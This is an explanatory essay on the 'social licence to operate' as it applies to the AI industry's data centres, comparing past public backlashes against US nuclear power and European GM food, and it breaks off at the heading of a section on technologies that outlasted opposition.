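# Public Consent and the AI Industry: What Past Technology Backlashes Show

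## What is a social licence, and how is one lost?

On 20 January 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that the artificial intelligence (AI) industry would "quickly lose even the social permission to take something like energy" if people saw no benefit from tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and produce. His remarks were reported in PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026). The benefits he meant were better health, education and productivity, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers*. He also warned that AI could turn into a speculative bubble unless its use spread beyond big technology companies and wealthy economies, according to the Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026).

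The permission Nadella described has an older name, the social licence, or "social licence to operate". It means the continuing acceptance of a company, project or industry by the people it affects. A related term, legitimacy, means the general belief that an organisation's conduct and power are proper. A company can hold every permit the law requires and still lack a social licence. Neighbours may then protest, officials may stall, and voters may elect candidates who promise to refuse the next application. In 2026, *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, by World Economic Forum staff members Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, applied the term directly to AI and called public acceptance a prerequisite for building its infrastructure.

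### Origin of the term

Most accounts credit the phrase "social licence" to Jim Cooney, an executive at the mining company Placer Dome, who used it in March 1997. Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conceptualising social licence to operate* that mining companies were moving into countries where they could not predict their reception, and that new communications allowed people living beside a remote mine to damage its owner's finances and reputation. Cooney argued that a company in this position had to do more than the host country's regulations required.

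Cooney spread the phrase but did not coin it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, found three earlier uses: an American doctoral thesis about colleges, a June 1996 speech by a Shell director, and an August 1996 newspaper report in which the head of National Australia Bank said that banks had only a tenuous hold on theirs. All three used the words in passing, as if everyone knew them. A British inquiry into the future of business, run by the Royal Society of Arts from 1993 to 1995, had already used the shorter "licence to operate" with the same meaning. Mark Goyder, the inquiry's director, told Vanclay that he picked up the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was common in the extractive industries. The usual story is therefore roughly right about which industries the idea came from.

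Chemical companies talked the same way. In 1996 Simon de Bree, president of the European chemical industry's trade body, said that the industry's poor image made it hard to find land, obtain permits and use new technologies, and made governments more willing to tax it. His list fairly describes what an industry loses when it loses public acceptance.

A mining case from the same year, which Vanclay also reproduces, shows how a single company could get into this position. Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the Australian company BHP, said that any company needed a "social licence", meaning broad community consent. He admitted that BHP had mishandled its relations with people along the Ok Tedi river system in Papua New Guinea. The company had not paid enough attention to the group living where the sediment was worst. "We talked to them, but we hadn't listened to them carefully enough," Ellis said.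 The landholders went to court, and BHP settled with them in June 1996.

### Levels of acceptance

The word "licence" suggests that a company either has one or does not. Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, whose work on mining shaped much of the later research, proposed a ladder instead:

- Withheld or withdrawn: people do not regard the project as legitimate and may work against it.
- Acceptance: people regard the project as legitimate enough to let it proceed, without necessarily liking it.
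- Approval: people also find the company credible, usually because the two sides have negotiated who is responsible for what and the company has kept to it.
- Identification: people trust the company so fully that they treat the project as partly their own. Few projects get this far.

A project moves up the ladder by gaining first legitimacy, then credibility, then trust, and it can slide back down.

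CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used such a ladder to survey residents of Queensland's Western Downs region about coal seam gas, which companies extract from underground coal beds. Its five steps were "reject", "tolerate", "accept", "approve" and "embrace". In 2016, as the researchers wrote in The Conversation, 13% of residents rejected the industry, 68% tolerated or accepted it, and 19% approved of it or embraced it. The industry was therefore operating in a region where about four in five residents stopped short of approving of it. CSIRO (2025) reports that by 2024 the share who approved of or embraced the industry had grown, and the share who rejected or merely tolerated it had fallen. Some of that change could reflect people moving in and out of the region, since a survey of current residents misses anyone who has left.

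### How trust produces acceptance

Thomson and Boutilier's ladder describes where people stand but doesn't explain what moves them. The best-known attempt to measure that is a model by two CSIRO researchers, Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*. They tracked residents' attitudes in one Australian mining region over time and tested how those attitudes were related using path analysis, a statistical method that estimates a chain of linked relationships.

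The chain begins with what residents experience. They meet people from the company, and those meetings go well or badly. They form a view of procedural fairness, meaning whether the company made its decisions openly and gave them a real hearing. They also live with the mine's effects on the town's social infrastructure, such as its housing and health services. From all this they infer whether the company deserves trust, and that judgement in turn shapes whether they accept the mine. In simplified form:

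trust = a × quality of contact + b × fairness − c × negative impacts

acceptance = d × trust

The effect of fairness on acceptance through trust is then b × d, which is zero if fair treatment does nothing to raise trust (b = 0) or trust does nothing to raise acceptance (d = 0). Moffat and Zhang found that good contact, fair procedure and the mine's negative impacts all had a significant effect on acceptance through trust. They also argued that spending money on community programmes is not enough by itself. This fits the model, since a new sports ground does little to win acceptance for a company whose neighbours think it ignored them.

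This evidence has limits. Residents who already like a mine may remember its staff as fair and friendly, so acceptance may partly cause these impressions rather than result from them. Following people over time helps to establish which attitude came first, but cannot rule out a third factor behind both, such as having a relative who works at the mine. The data also came from one region. Kleene's (2020) master's dissertation, *On granting a social license to operate*, tested the model near a mine in southern Portugal and got the same basic result. Kleene thought the original study had measured impacts poorly, so the dissertation separated good effects from bad ones and found that the good effects had more influence. This usefully corrects a model built around harm, though it too comes from a single site.

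### From a bad opinion to a refusal

Stuart and colleagues reviewed more than thirty papers on the social licence and drew from them a sequence that starts earlier and ends later than Moffat and Zhang's model. A person takes in information about a project, forms perceptions of the project and of what other people think about it, weighs those perceptions, and reaches a judgement about legitimacy and trust. The person then either acts on that judgement or doesn't. Someone who keeps quiet, or who has no power over the company, can completely reject a project such as a mine without affecting it. A company notices that it has lost its social licence only when enough people turn against it and some of them are able to obstruct it.

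Much of the information at the start of the sequence arrives second-hand, through gossip, officials and the press, and whoever passes it on has already selected from it. This selection is called framing, which means choosing which aspects of a technology to stress, and so what people judge it by. Nadella framed AI's energy use in two ways at Davos. When he described electricity as a scarce resource that AI must justify using by improving health, he asked listeners to judge the industry by its benefits to the public. In the same appearance, Windows Central reports, he also said that the cost of energy would help to decide which country wins the AI race. A listener who accepts that frame may regard a new power line as a national necessity.

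### Sites, companies and industries

AI companies train their models and answer users' requests in data centres, warehouse-like buildings full of computer servers. Very large ones, called hyperscale data centres, often draw as much power as a city. The servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so operators have to cool them, and many cooling systems consume water. In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026) name water, electricity and land as the shared resources that a data centre needs from its surroundings, and add the community's willingness to host it. Demand for all of these is growing. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes cite forecasts that data centres worldwide could need up to 165% more power in 2030 than in 2023. The comparison with mining is loose in one respect, because a mine has to be where the ore is, while the developer of a data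 centre can usually choose among several places with enough land and power. If one town refuses, the developer may build in another.

Suppose that a nurse uses a chatbot every day to draft letters and also speaks at a council meeting against the data centre planned behind her house. Her positions are consistent, because the chatbot would work just as well if the data centre were built two hundred miles away, where it wouldn't draw on her town's water and power lines. Wide use of a product is therefore weak evidence that any particular place will agree to host the data centres it needs. In 2007, Rolf Wüstenhagen and colleagues distinguished the market's acceptance of a technology from its acceptance by local communities and by society at large.

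People can accept or refuse a site, a company or an industry, and refusing one does not always mean refusing the others. The nurse objects to a site. At Ok Tedi the dispute began over damage along one river system and later extended to the company. When BHP applied to mine diamonds in northern Canada, people from the Ok Tedi region spoke against it during a two-year public review. BHP still got its Canadian licence, so its record at Ok Tedi brought it opposition elsewhere but did not keep it out. Refusal of a whole industry is rarer. The Scottish Government cited the lack of a social licence when it announced a ban on fracking, despite expert evidence that regulators could make the practice safe. Such a ban applies to careful and careless drillers alike. Goyder anticipated this problem in 1993, when he wrote that the behaviour of business as a whole would affect each company's licence.

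### Criticism of the idea

Unlike a legal permit, a social licence has no issuer, written conditions or route of appeal. Researchers still disagree about whose approval counts and how much of a community has to agree. In the late 1990s, managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition and could not find one, "so we made one up", one of them told a newspaper. They defined it as meeting social expectations that go beyond the law.

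Companies can easily interpret a term this loose to suit themselves. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, trace its rise to *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report on mining and sustainable development that portrayed an industry under threat from its opponents. They see the social licence as the industry's attempt to counter that threat and stay viable. Although they grant that it made mining companies talk more about social questions, they argue that its main failure was to offer no shared plan for development and no way to win back the confidence of affected communities, because companies kept treating those communities as a risk to manage. Stuart and colleagues describe how some companies do this by confining discussion to local issues, marginalising dissent and looking after their reputation, and then claim to have the licence.

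*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, makes much the same complaint about data centres. Communities often report that developers consulted them but did not listen, collecting information without sharing power. The institute is arguing a case and does not count how often this happens. Still, the complaint points to a weakness in Moffat and Zhang's model, which measures whether residents feel a process was fair. A company with patient, courteous staff might score well while keeping every important decision to itself.

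Defenders of the idea reply that public refusal has real consequences, whatever one thinks of the metaphor. Opponents can disrupt a project and sometimes stop it, protests cost companies money, as researchers have since measured, and one company's dispute can make stricter rules for its competitors politically attractive. Vanclay thinks the concept is worth keeping, but he concedes to critics that the social licence is only a metaphor, that nobody should try to measure it, and that a company cannot award it to itself. He adds that protest shows a licence is missing, but that people who don't protest have not necessarily granted one. If he is right, the Queensland surveys are a useful record of attitudes but do not establish consent.

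Stuart and colleagues point out, though, that the argument from cost protects only communities that can impose costs. A poor, divided or marginalised community may object just as strongly but be unable to delay a project, and a company that treats the social licence purely as a business risk can then ignore its objections. Some writers would therefore tie the social licence to free, prior and informed consent, a principle best known from the rights of Indigenous peoples, under which a community may grant or withdraw its permission. A refusal would then count even if the community could not delay the work.

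## How did nuclear power and genetically modified food lose public support?

Nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified (GM) food in Europe both had official approval when they met public opposition. Opponents imposed costs on both industries, but by different means. A reactor needed a licence, and objectors could delay it through the licensing hearings. GM food needed shelf space, and a few supermarket chains controlled most of it.

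### Nuclear power's early promises

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected that people would one day read about famine only in history books. Congress had told the AEC that year to build up a commercial nuclear industry, and the agency also licensed the reactors and policed their safety.

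Nuclear power first undercut coal in December 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt of capacity. Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978) describes this as a "turnkey" contract, under which the manufacturer promised a finished plant at a fixed price and paid for any overrun. Manufacturers sold 13 plants this way by mid-1966, and annual orders rose from 7 reactors in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Because the manufacturers were absorbing much of the true cost, the prices that attracted utilities were a poor guide to what later reactors would cost.

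Some communities opposed nuclear plants early on. Residents of Bodega Bay in northern California fought a reactor that Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build close to the San Andreas Fault, and the company abandoned the plan in 1964. Larger movements later formed against the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire and Diablo Canyon in California. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, activists at these sites had to learn enough engineering to find each plant's faults and enough regulatory law to argue about them. In 1971, a federal court's Calvert Cliffs ruling required the AEC to weigh environmental effects when it licensed a reactor, which gave objectors much more to contest.

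Most Americans did not share the activists' view. In a 1976 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 48% wanted more nuclear plants and 31% did not. That June, California's voters rejected a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power by about two to one. The state legislature had just passed a milder law that barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The United States still has no permanent solution for that waste.

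### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation got out. But the plant's owner and officials contradicted one another for days, and more than 100,000 people left the area.

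After the Three Mile Island accident, American supporters of nuclear power still outnumbered opponents, but by a smaller margin, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of national and state polls. Supporters had led by two to one in a Harris poll of October 1978. In one poll, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had made no difference. Reactions also varied abroad. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* compares surveys from before and after the accident and finds that opposition rose sharply in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France.

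Researchers disagree about when most Americans turned against building more reactors. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports on an analysis of 26 years of polls by the sociologist Eugene Rosa. He concluded that opinion was about evenly split after Three Mile Island, and that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, as nuclear weapons were building up in Europe. In his view, American opinion changed little after the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, which spread radioactive material across much of Europe. An article in the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* argues instead that Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public firmly hostile. Both accounts agree that most Americans ended up opposed. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it.

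Gallup, the polling company, also found far more people unwilling to have a nuclear plant nearby in 1986 than in 1976. It attributes the change to both accidents, but polls taken ten years apart cannot show how much each accident contributed.

### Dread and expected deaths

The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time, and investigators expected its radiation to cause few or no later deaths. The best-known explanation for why it still mattered so much comes from work that the psychologist Paul Slovic began in the 1970s with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein.

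Researchers asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and fifteen risk experts to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. The students and League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The students and League members also estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of the thirty in an average year, so their ranking did not come from a belief that reactors were routinely killing large numbers of people. When asked about an especially disastrous year, however, many of them guessed tens of thousands of deaths or more.

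The researchers also asked people to rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk and whether they could control it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end of almost every scale, and the experts rated its qualities much as everyone else did. Later studies with more hazards and more scales reduced the ratings to two main dimensions. The first, dread, covers risks that people find catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and unfairly shared. The second, unfamiliarity, covers risks that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. The public's sense of risk rose mainly with dread and less with unfamiliarity, while the experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths closely.

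Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Take one hazard that kills 100 people every year, and another with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100,000:

first hazard: 1 × 100 = 100 expected deaths a year

second hazard: 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

An expert who judges risk by expected deaths will call two technologies equally risky if both are expected to kill the same number of people. Slovic's results imply that most people may still fear one far more than the other, particularly if nobody asked them whether they wanted to live with it. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he added that people treat an accident as a signal of how risky a technology is. The public learns little new about railways from a train crash, even when passengers die, while a small failure in a poorly understood technology can lead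 people to suspect that its managers have lost control.

Slovic (2012) points out in *The perception gap* that people accept medical X-rays, which most radiation experts consider riskier than the public does. Patients trust the people who run the machine and can see what they personally gain from it. People therefore don't object to radiation itself, and they find the same physical hazard more acceptable when the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit.

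The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that these studies look stronger than they are because they mostly correlate average ratings across hazards, which removes the disagreement between individuals. When he tried to predict how risky a particular person would find a hazard, dread and unfamiliarity explained only around a fifth of the variation. Dread can explain why nuclear power was vulnerable, but not why support fell when it did. Reactors had been unfamiliar, and associated with the bomb, since 1945, yet supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one.

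### How the press framed nuclear power

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), William Gamson and Andre Modigliani looked for part of the explanation in the news. They examined television reports, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 until after Chernobyl, and sorted the material into "packages", each built around one central idea about what the issue was.

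Until the late 1960s, nuclear power was almost always framed as "progress," the next step in technological development. When part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, the press paid little attention. Other frames appeared during the 1970s. Some people saw reactors as an answer to the oil embargo ("energy independence"). Others objected that profit-seeking companies were running plants the public couldn't control ("public accountability"), or that the plants were a bad investment ("not cost effective"). Still others believed that people had started something they could no longer stop ("runaway").

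By 1979, reporters could draw on several existing critical interpretations of nuclear power and call organised opponents for comment. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes public accountability and runaway technology as the leading frames after the Three Mile Island accident, and gives the example of a *Time* magazine cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare" over a picture of the reactor. Journalists then looked for bad construction and poor management at other plants, so coverage of one accident grew into coverage of the whole industry.

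The comparison between Fermi and Three Mile Island is suggestive but not a clean test. Fermi was a much smaller reactor and its accident led to no evacuation, so it would probably have made less news in any decade. Gamson and Modigliani also treated news coverage and public opinion as parallel processes, and did not claim that the press had changed the public's mind. In their account, people combine what they read with their own experience and what their friends say.

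### Did costs stop the reactors first?

A rival explanation is that rising costs and weak demand had already finished the industry, so none of this did it much harm. The record of orders gives considerable support to that view. The figures below come from Montgomery and Quirk.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Net orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 33 |
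| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 32 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | −7 |

Reactor orders collapsed more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident, while polls still showed clear support for nuclear power. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, dates the end of the boom to 1974. After the oil shock, customers used less electricity than utilities had forecast, and inflation made it hard to borrow for projects that took eight years to build. By the end of September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors. They never finished any reactor they ordered after 1973. Davis writes for the American Nuclear Society, which has an interest in nuclear power's reputation, but Hultman and Koomey (2013) similarly report that 40% of reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

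Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue the opposite, that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet and led to decades of stagnation. They begin from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. Utilities had in practice given up on that goal by 1975, so the accident cannot have stopped them from reaching it. It could still have made a recovery less likely. Utilities might have started ordering reactors again in the 1980s if demand had picked up and public opinion had stayed favourable, though nobody can know whether they would have.

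Public opposition also probably contributed to rising costs, so the two were less separate than the rival account suggests. The average reported cost of a newly finished reactor rose from $217 per kilowatt in 1972 to $560 in 1976, much faster than inflation. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the increase before 1970 to bottlenecks, such as shortages at equipment suppliers. For the years after 1970, they mainly blame changes that objectors had won in the licensing process, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. Their conclusion deserves only moderate weight because it rests on a history of the industry, as they thought the data too poor for a statistical estimate. Coal plants also became more expensive in those years without facing the same objectors, so opposition may not explain all of the increase in reactor costs.

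The cost of building American nuclear plants kept rising after the Three Mile Island accident. *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables* (2023) cites estimates for a large reactor of $4,700 per kilowatt before the accident and $9,512 after it, both in 2018 dollars. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites government-sponsored reports that attribute 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Much of that work went into reviews, inspections and paperwork to show regulators that plants met their requirements. Some of those requirements were a response to the accident, but costs had begun rising before it.

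Most likely, weak demand and high costs ended new reactor orders, after a determined minority had helped to raise those costs, and the majority turned against nuclear power later. This fits the point in Stuart and colleagues' review that a negative opinion matters once someone who holds it can obstruct the project. In the early 1970s, a few hundred well-prepared objectors could affect a reactor project more than millions of poll respondents who mildly favoured nuclear power.

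### The recovery in support

Americans have since warmed to nuclear power again. In March 2025, 61% favoured using it to produce electricity, one point below the 2010 record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. Support was already 57% when Gallup first asked in 1994. People could evidently accept existing reactors while opposing new ones, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. Support for building more plants rose from 43% to about 60% by the spring of 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*.

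Public opinion on nuclear power has not closely followed accidents since 2010. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, yet supporters outnumbered opponents in Gallup's polls until 2015. The only majority against nuclear power came in 2016, when fuel was cheap. Gallup suggests that support rises when energy is expensive, and that inflation in recent years may have increased it.

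The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found still higher support in May 2026, with 77% in favour and 23% against. Those figures include no undecided group, and the survey's report also gives advice on how to win people over. Only 30% were strongly in favour and 5% strongly against, so about two-thirds could plausibly move either way after another accident or another rise in bills.

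Americans are also less supportive of nuclear power when the plant would be near their homes. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46% want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup first asked in 2013. But 53% would oppose a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001. The site also matters. When Bisconti asked about adding a small reactor beside the nearest existing nuclear plant, 70% found it acceptable, perhaps because people don't feel they are giving anything up when a site already has reactors.

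### GM food arrives in Europe

GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, developed a soya plant that survived the company's own weedkiller, Roundup. Farmers could spray the whole field and kill only the weeds, but shoppers gained nothing they would notice.

The EU approved imports of this soya in April 1996, and the first cargoes arrived that autumn. American exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones and turned down European retailers' requests to ship them separately. Soya goes into a large share of processed food, from bread to chocolate, and EU law did not yet require GM soya to be labelled, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid it.

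Genetically modified food arrived in Britain at a bad time. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", had been spreading through British cattle since the 1980s, and ministers had repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of ten cases of a new and fatal human brain disease. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and had left people feeling betrayed.

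BSE changed how people heard official statements about food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran focus groups in five countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). Participants asked who needed GM crops, who had decided to introduce them and who would pay if something went wrong. They did not demand that food be risk-free, and they cited BSE as an example of how regulators normally behave. Focus groups cannot show how common such views were, but these make it hard to argue that Europeans had simply misunderstood the science.

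### Monsanto's campaign and the supermarkets

In June 1998 Monsanto began a newspaper advertising campaign in Britain that cost about £1 million. The advertisements described GM crops as safe, good for the environment and a way to feed a growing world population. One headline began, "Worrying about starving future generations won't feed them," and continued that biotechnology would. Monsanto also printed contact details for critics such as Greenpeace, an unusual gesture of openness.

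Monsanto's advertising campaign did not win the public over. Delegates from several African countries publicly objected to the company using the image of their hungry people to sell its products. Britain's advertising regulator later upheld several complaints that the advertisements had misled readers. In the autumn of 1998, Monsanto's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, warned the company of "an ongoing collapse of public support" in a memo that Greenpeace obtained. The campaign may not have caused that collapse, since other things also went wrong in the same months. In August, Árpád Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. The institute suspended him, and the Royal Society later judged the work flawed, but by then newspapers were campaigning against what they called "Frankenstein food".

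Supermarkets then removed GM ingredients that regulators had allowed. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, took them out of its own-brand products in 1998. Larger rivals, including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco, followed in the spring of 1999, as did food manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé in Britain. These companies had a commercial reason to switch even if they didn't believe GM food was dangerous. Non-GM soya cost them a little more, but the last chain to sell GM soya might have lost customers.

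Governments took longer to act. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU never formally adopted a temporary ban, but it approved no new GM crops or foods between late 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unlawfully delayed its decisions. By then the EU had labelling rules, and few shops wanted to sell food labelled as GM.

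Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chief executive, told a Greenpeace conference in October 1999 that the company had probably "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded".

### Zeneca's tomato purée

British shoppers did not always avoid GM food. In February 1996 the British company Zeneca introduced a purée made from GM tomatoes, which Sainsbury's and Safeway sold under their own brands. Scientists had suppressed an enzyme that softens the fruit as it ripens, which reduced crop waste and the energy needed for processing. The cans were clearly labelled as containing genetically modified tomatoes and were sold beside ordinary purée. They cost the same per can but held about a fifth more.

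The two chains sold around 1.8 million cans by early 1999, and for a time the GM purée outsold ordinary purée in many stores. Most of those sales came after the BSE announcement, so a general fear of food technology cannot explain the later backlash against GM soya.

Zeneca gave shoppers a label, an alternative and more purée for their money, whereas Monsanto's soya reached them without their knowledge and saved money for others. Other differences between the two cases may also have affected how the public reacted. Zeneca started with one product at two well-known British retailers, before the campaigns against GM food had got going, and some people may have bought a can out of curiosity. Monsanto was a foreign company whose soya went into thousands of products, so it would have attracted more attention however well it behaved.

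Zeneca's conduct did not save its purée either. Sales fell from autumn 1998, and the supermarkets withdrew it in 1999 when they removed GM ingredients from their shelves. A retailer that had just advertised itself as free of GM ingredients could hardly keep selling a can with a GM label on the front. The label had earned Zeneca its customers' confidence, but it also made the purée the easiest GM product to identify and remove.

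### Why the United States differed

American shoppers had no more choice than Europeans. The Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that genetically modified (GM) foods needed no special label if they did not differ in substance from ordinary ones, and by 2000 farmers were planting GM varieties on more than half of the country's soya fields. Most consumers took little notice, so a lack of choice does not produce a revolt on its own.

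*Worlds Apart?* (1999), by George Gaskell and colleagues, compared surveys and press coverage in Europe and the United States. Americans had much more confidence in the agencies that regulated their food, and Europeans were more likely to see GM food as menacing, believing, for example, that eating GM fruit could alter a person's genes. The United States had also not had a scandal over BSE (mad cow disease). People who trust the regulator have less need for labels because they can rely on it to check the food.

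Business structure also mattered. A few chains dominated British food retailing and sold much of the food under their own names, so campaigners could put pressure on a small number of companies with reputations to protect. American food retailing was less concentrated, and shoppers bought more manufacturers' brands. American farmers and seed companies also had a large stake in the crops, while many Europeans felt that a foreign company had imposed GM soya on them.

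Neither American acceptance nor European rejection of GM food was complete. Monsanto stopped selling its GM potatoes in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers had rejected them. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat because growers feared losing their export markets. European farmers, meanwhile, have continued to import large quantities of GM soya for animal feed, and the resulting meat and milk need no GM label. Resistance was strongest when shoppers could see a GM label on food they were about to eat.

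### Gene-edited crops in 2026

Newer methods such as gene editing, which EU law calls new genomic techniques, can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that plants made with such methods fell under the existing GM rules, which left them with little prospect of reaching the market. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a more permissive law. According to the European Commission, it came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028.

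The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises how the law will divide these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and exempts them from most of the GM rules. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2. They will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and national governments may forbid farmers to grow them. However small the change, a plant also falls into category 2 if it tolerates weedkiller or makes its own insecticide, the traits that made the first GM crops notorious.

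Bags of category 1 seed will be labelled for farmers, but food made from the crop will not be labelled for shoppers. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GM-free food sector, objects that this takes away consumers' freedom to choose and makes it much harder for producers to avoid the crops. Slovakia has asked the EU's highest court to annul the law. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports a second case from a group that includes a German organic plant-breeding association. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* attributes the near-absence of GM crops from European fields to opposition from consumers and the market.

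A similar argument is under way in Britain. *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules* (Case, 2026) reports a High Court ruling that officials had wrongly advised ministers about their powers to require labels on gene-edited food. Regulators in both places have concluded that many of these plants are no riskier than conventional ones and therefore need less regulation. Their critics are mostly asking for a way to tell the plants apart, which a finding of safety doesn't provide. Shoppers may not care, as most Americans did not in the 1990s, but under the law they will have few chances to show it before 2028.

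### Causes the two cases share, and where they differ

In both cases the people who bore the risk saw little of the benefit. A reactor's neighbours lived with the possibility of an accident while its electricity went to the whole region, and Monsanto's soya helped American farmers rather than European consumers. Support was higher where people could feel the benefit, as with Zeneca's fuller can of tomato paste. Bisconti's survey shows the same pattern for nuclear power. Among people who call energy a very serious problem, 44% strongly favour nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else.

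Nobody had asked the public to agree to either technology. Slovic's respondents rated nuclear power as an involuntary risk, and shoppers could not choose to avoid unlabelled GM soya. The American experience with GM food suggests that people will accept a risk they did not choose as long as they trust whoever is in charge. That trust was weak for nuclear power in America and GM food in Britain, because the responsible agencies had conflicting duties. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Britain's agriculture ministry looked after farmers' interests as well as food safety. Both governments eventually separated these duties. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Britain opened an independent Food Standards Agency in 2000. Public support did not recover quickly after either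 reform.

Reassurance failed in both cases, and Bisconti's research may help explain why. In 2026 she showed people eight favourable statements about nuclear power, four of them about safety. Respondents rated the statements highly, but the share strongly in favour of nuclear power rose only from 30% to 33%. A year earlier, a single graph comparing the reliability of different power sources had raised it from 29% to 44%. Bisconti suspects that talk of safety reminds people of danger. The two tests used different samples, and both measured opinion only a few minutes later, so they don't show whether the effects last. Still, the result fits the history. Gummer used a beefburger and Monsanto used advertisements to reassure people who were worried about safety, and both had a stake in the matter.

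Nuclear power and GM food are less alike in visible harm. Television viewers watched families leave the area around Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl killed people and emptied a city. GM food has had no comparable accident, and there is no confirmed case of an approved GM food making people ill. The visible harm in its case came from BSE, a separate problem that some of the same authorities had mishandled. An industry can evidently lose public acceptance without injuring anyone if people already have reason to distrust those who vouch for it.

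The economics of the two technologies differed even more. GM soya made money for the farmers who grew it, and Monsanto kept selling the seed in the Americas after Europe refused it. Supermarkets could change suppliers within months. An AI company can be refused both by communities and by customers, since it needs sites for its data centres, as nuclear companies do for reactors, and buyers for its chatbots, as the sellers of GM tomato purée did.

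A utility could not move a half-built reactor when local governments opposed it. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on a plant at Shoreham, New York. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required an emergency plan for the area around every reactor. In 1983, Suffolk County declared that Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan. The plant received its full operating licence in 1989, but by then the company had agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar, and the plant never supplied commercial power.

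## How did other technologies outlast early opposition?

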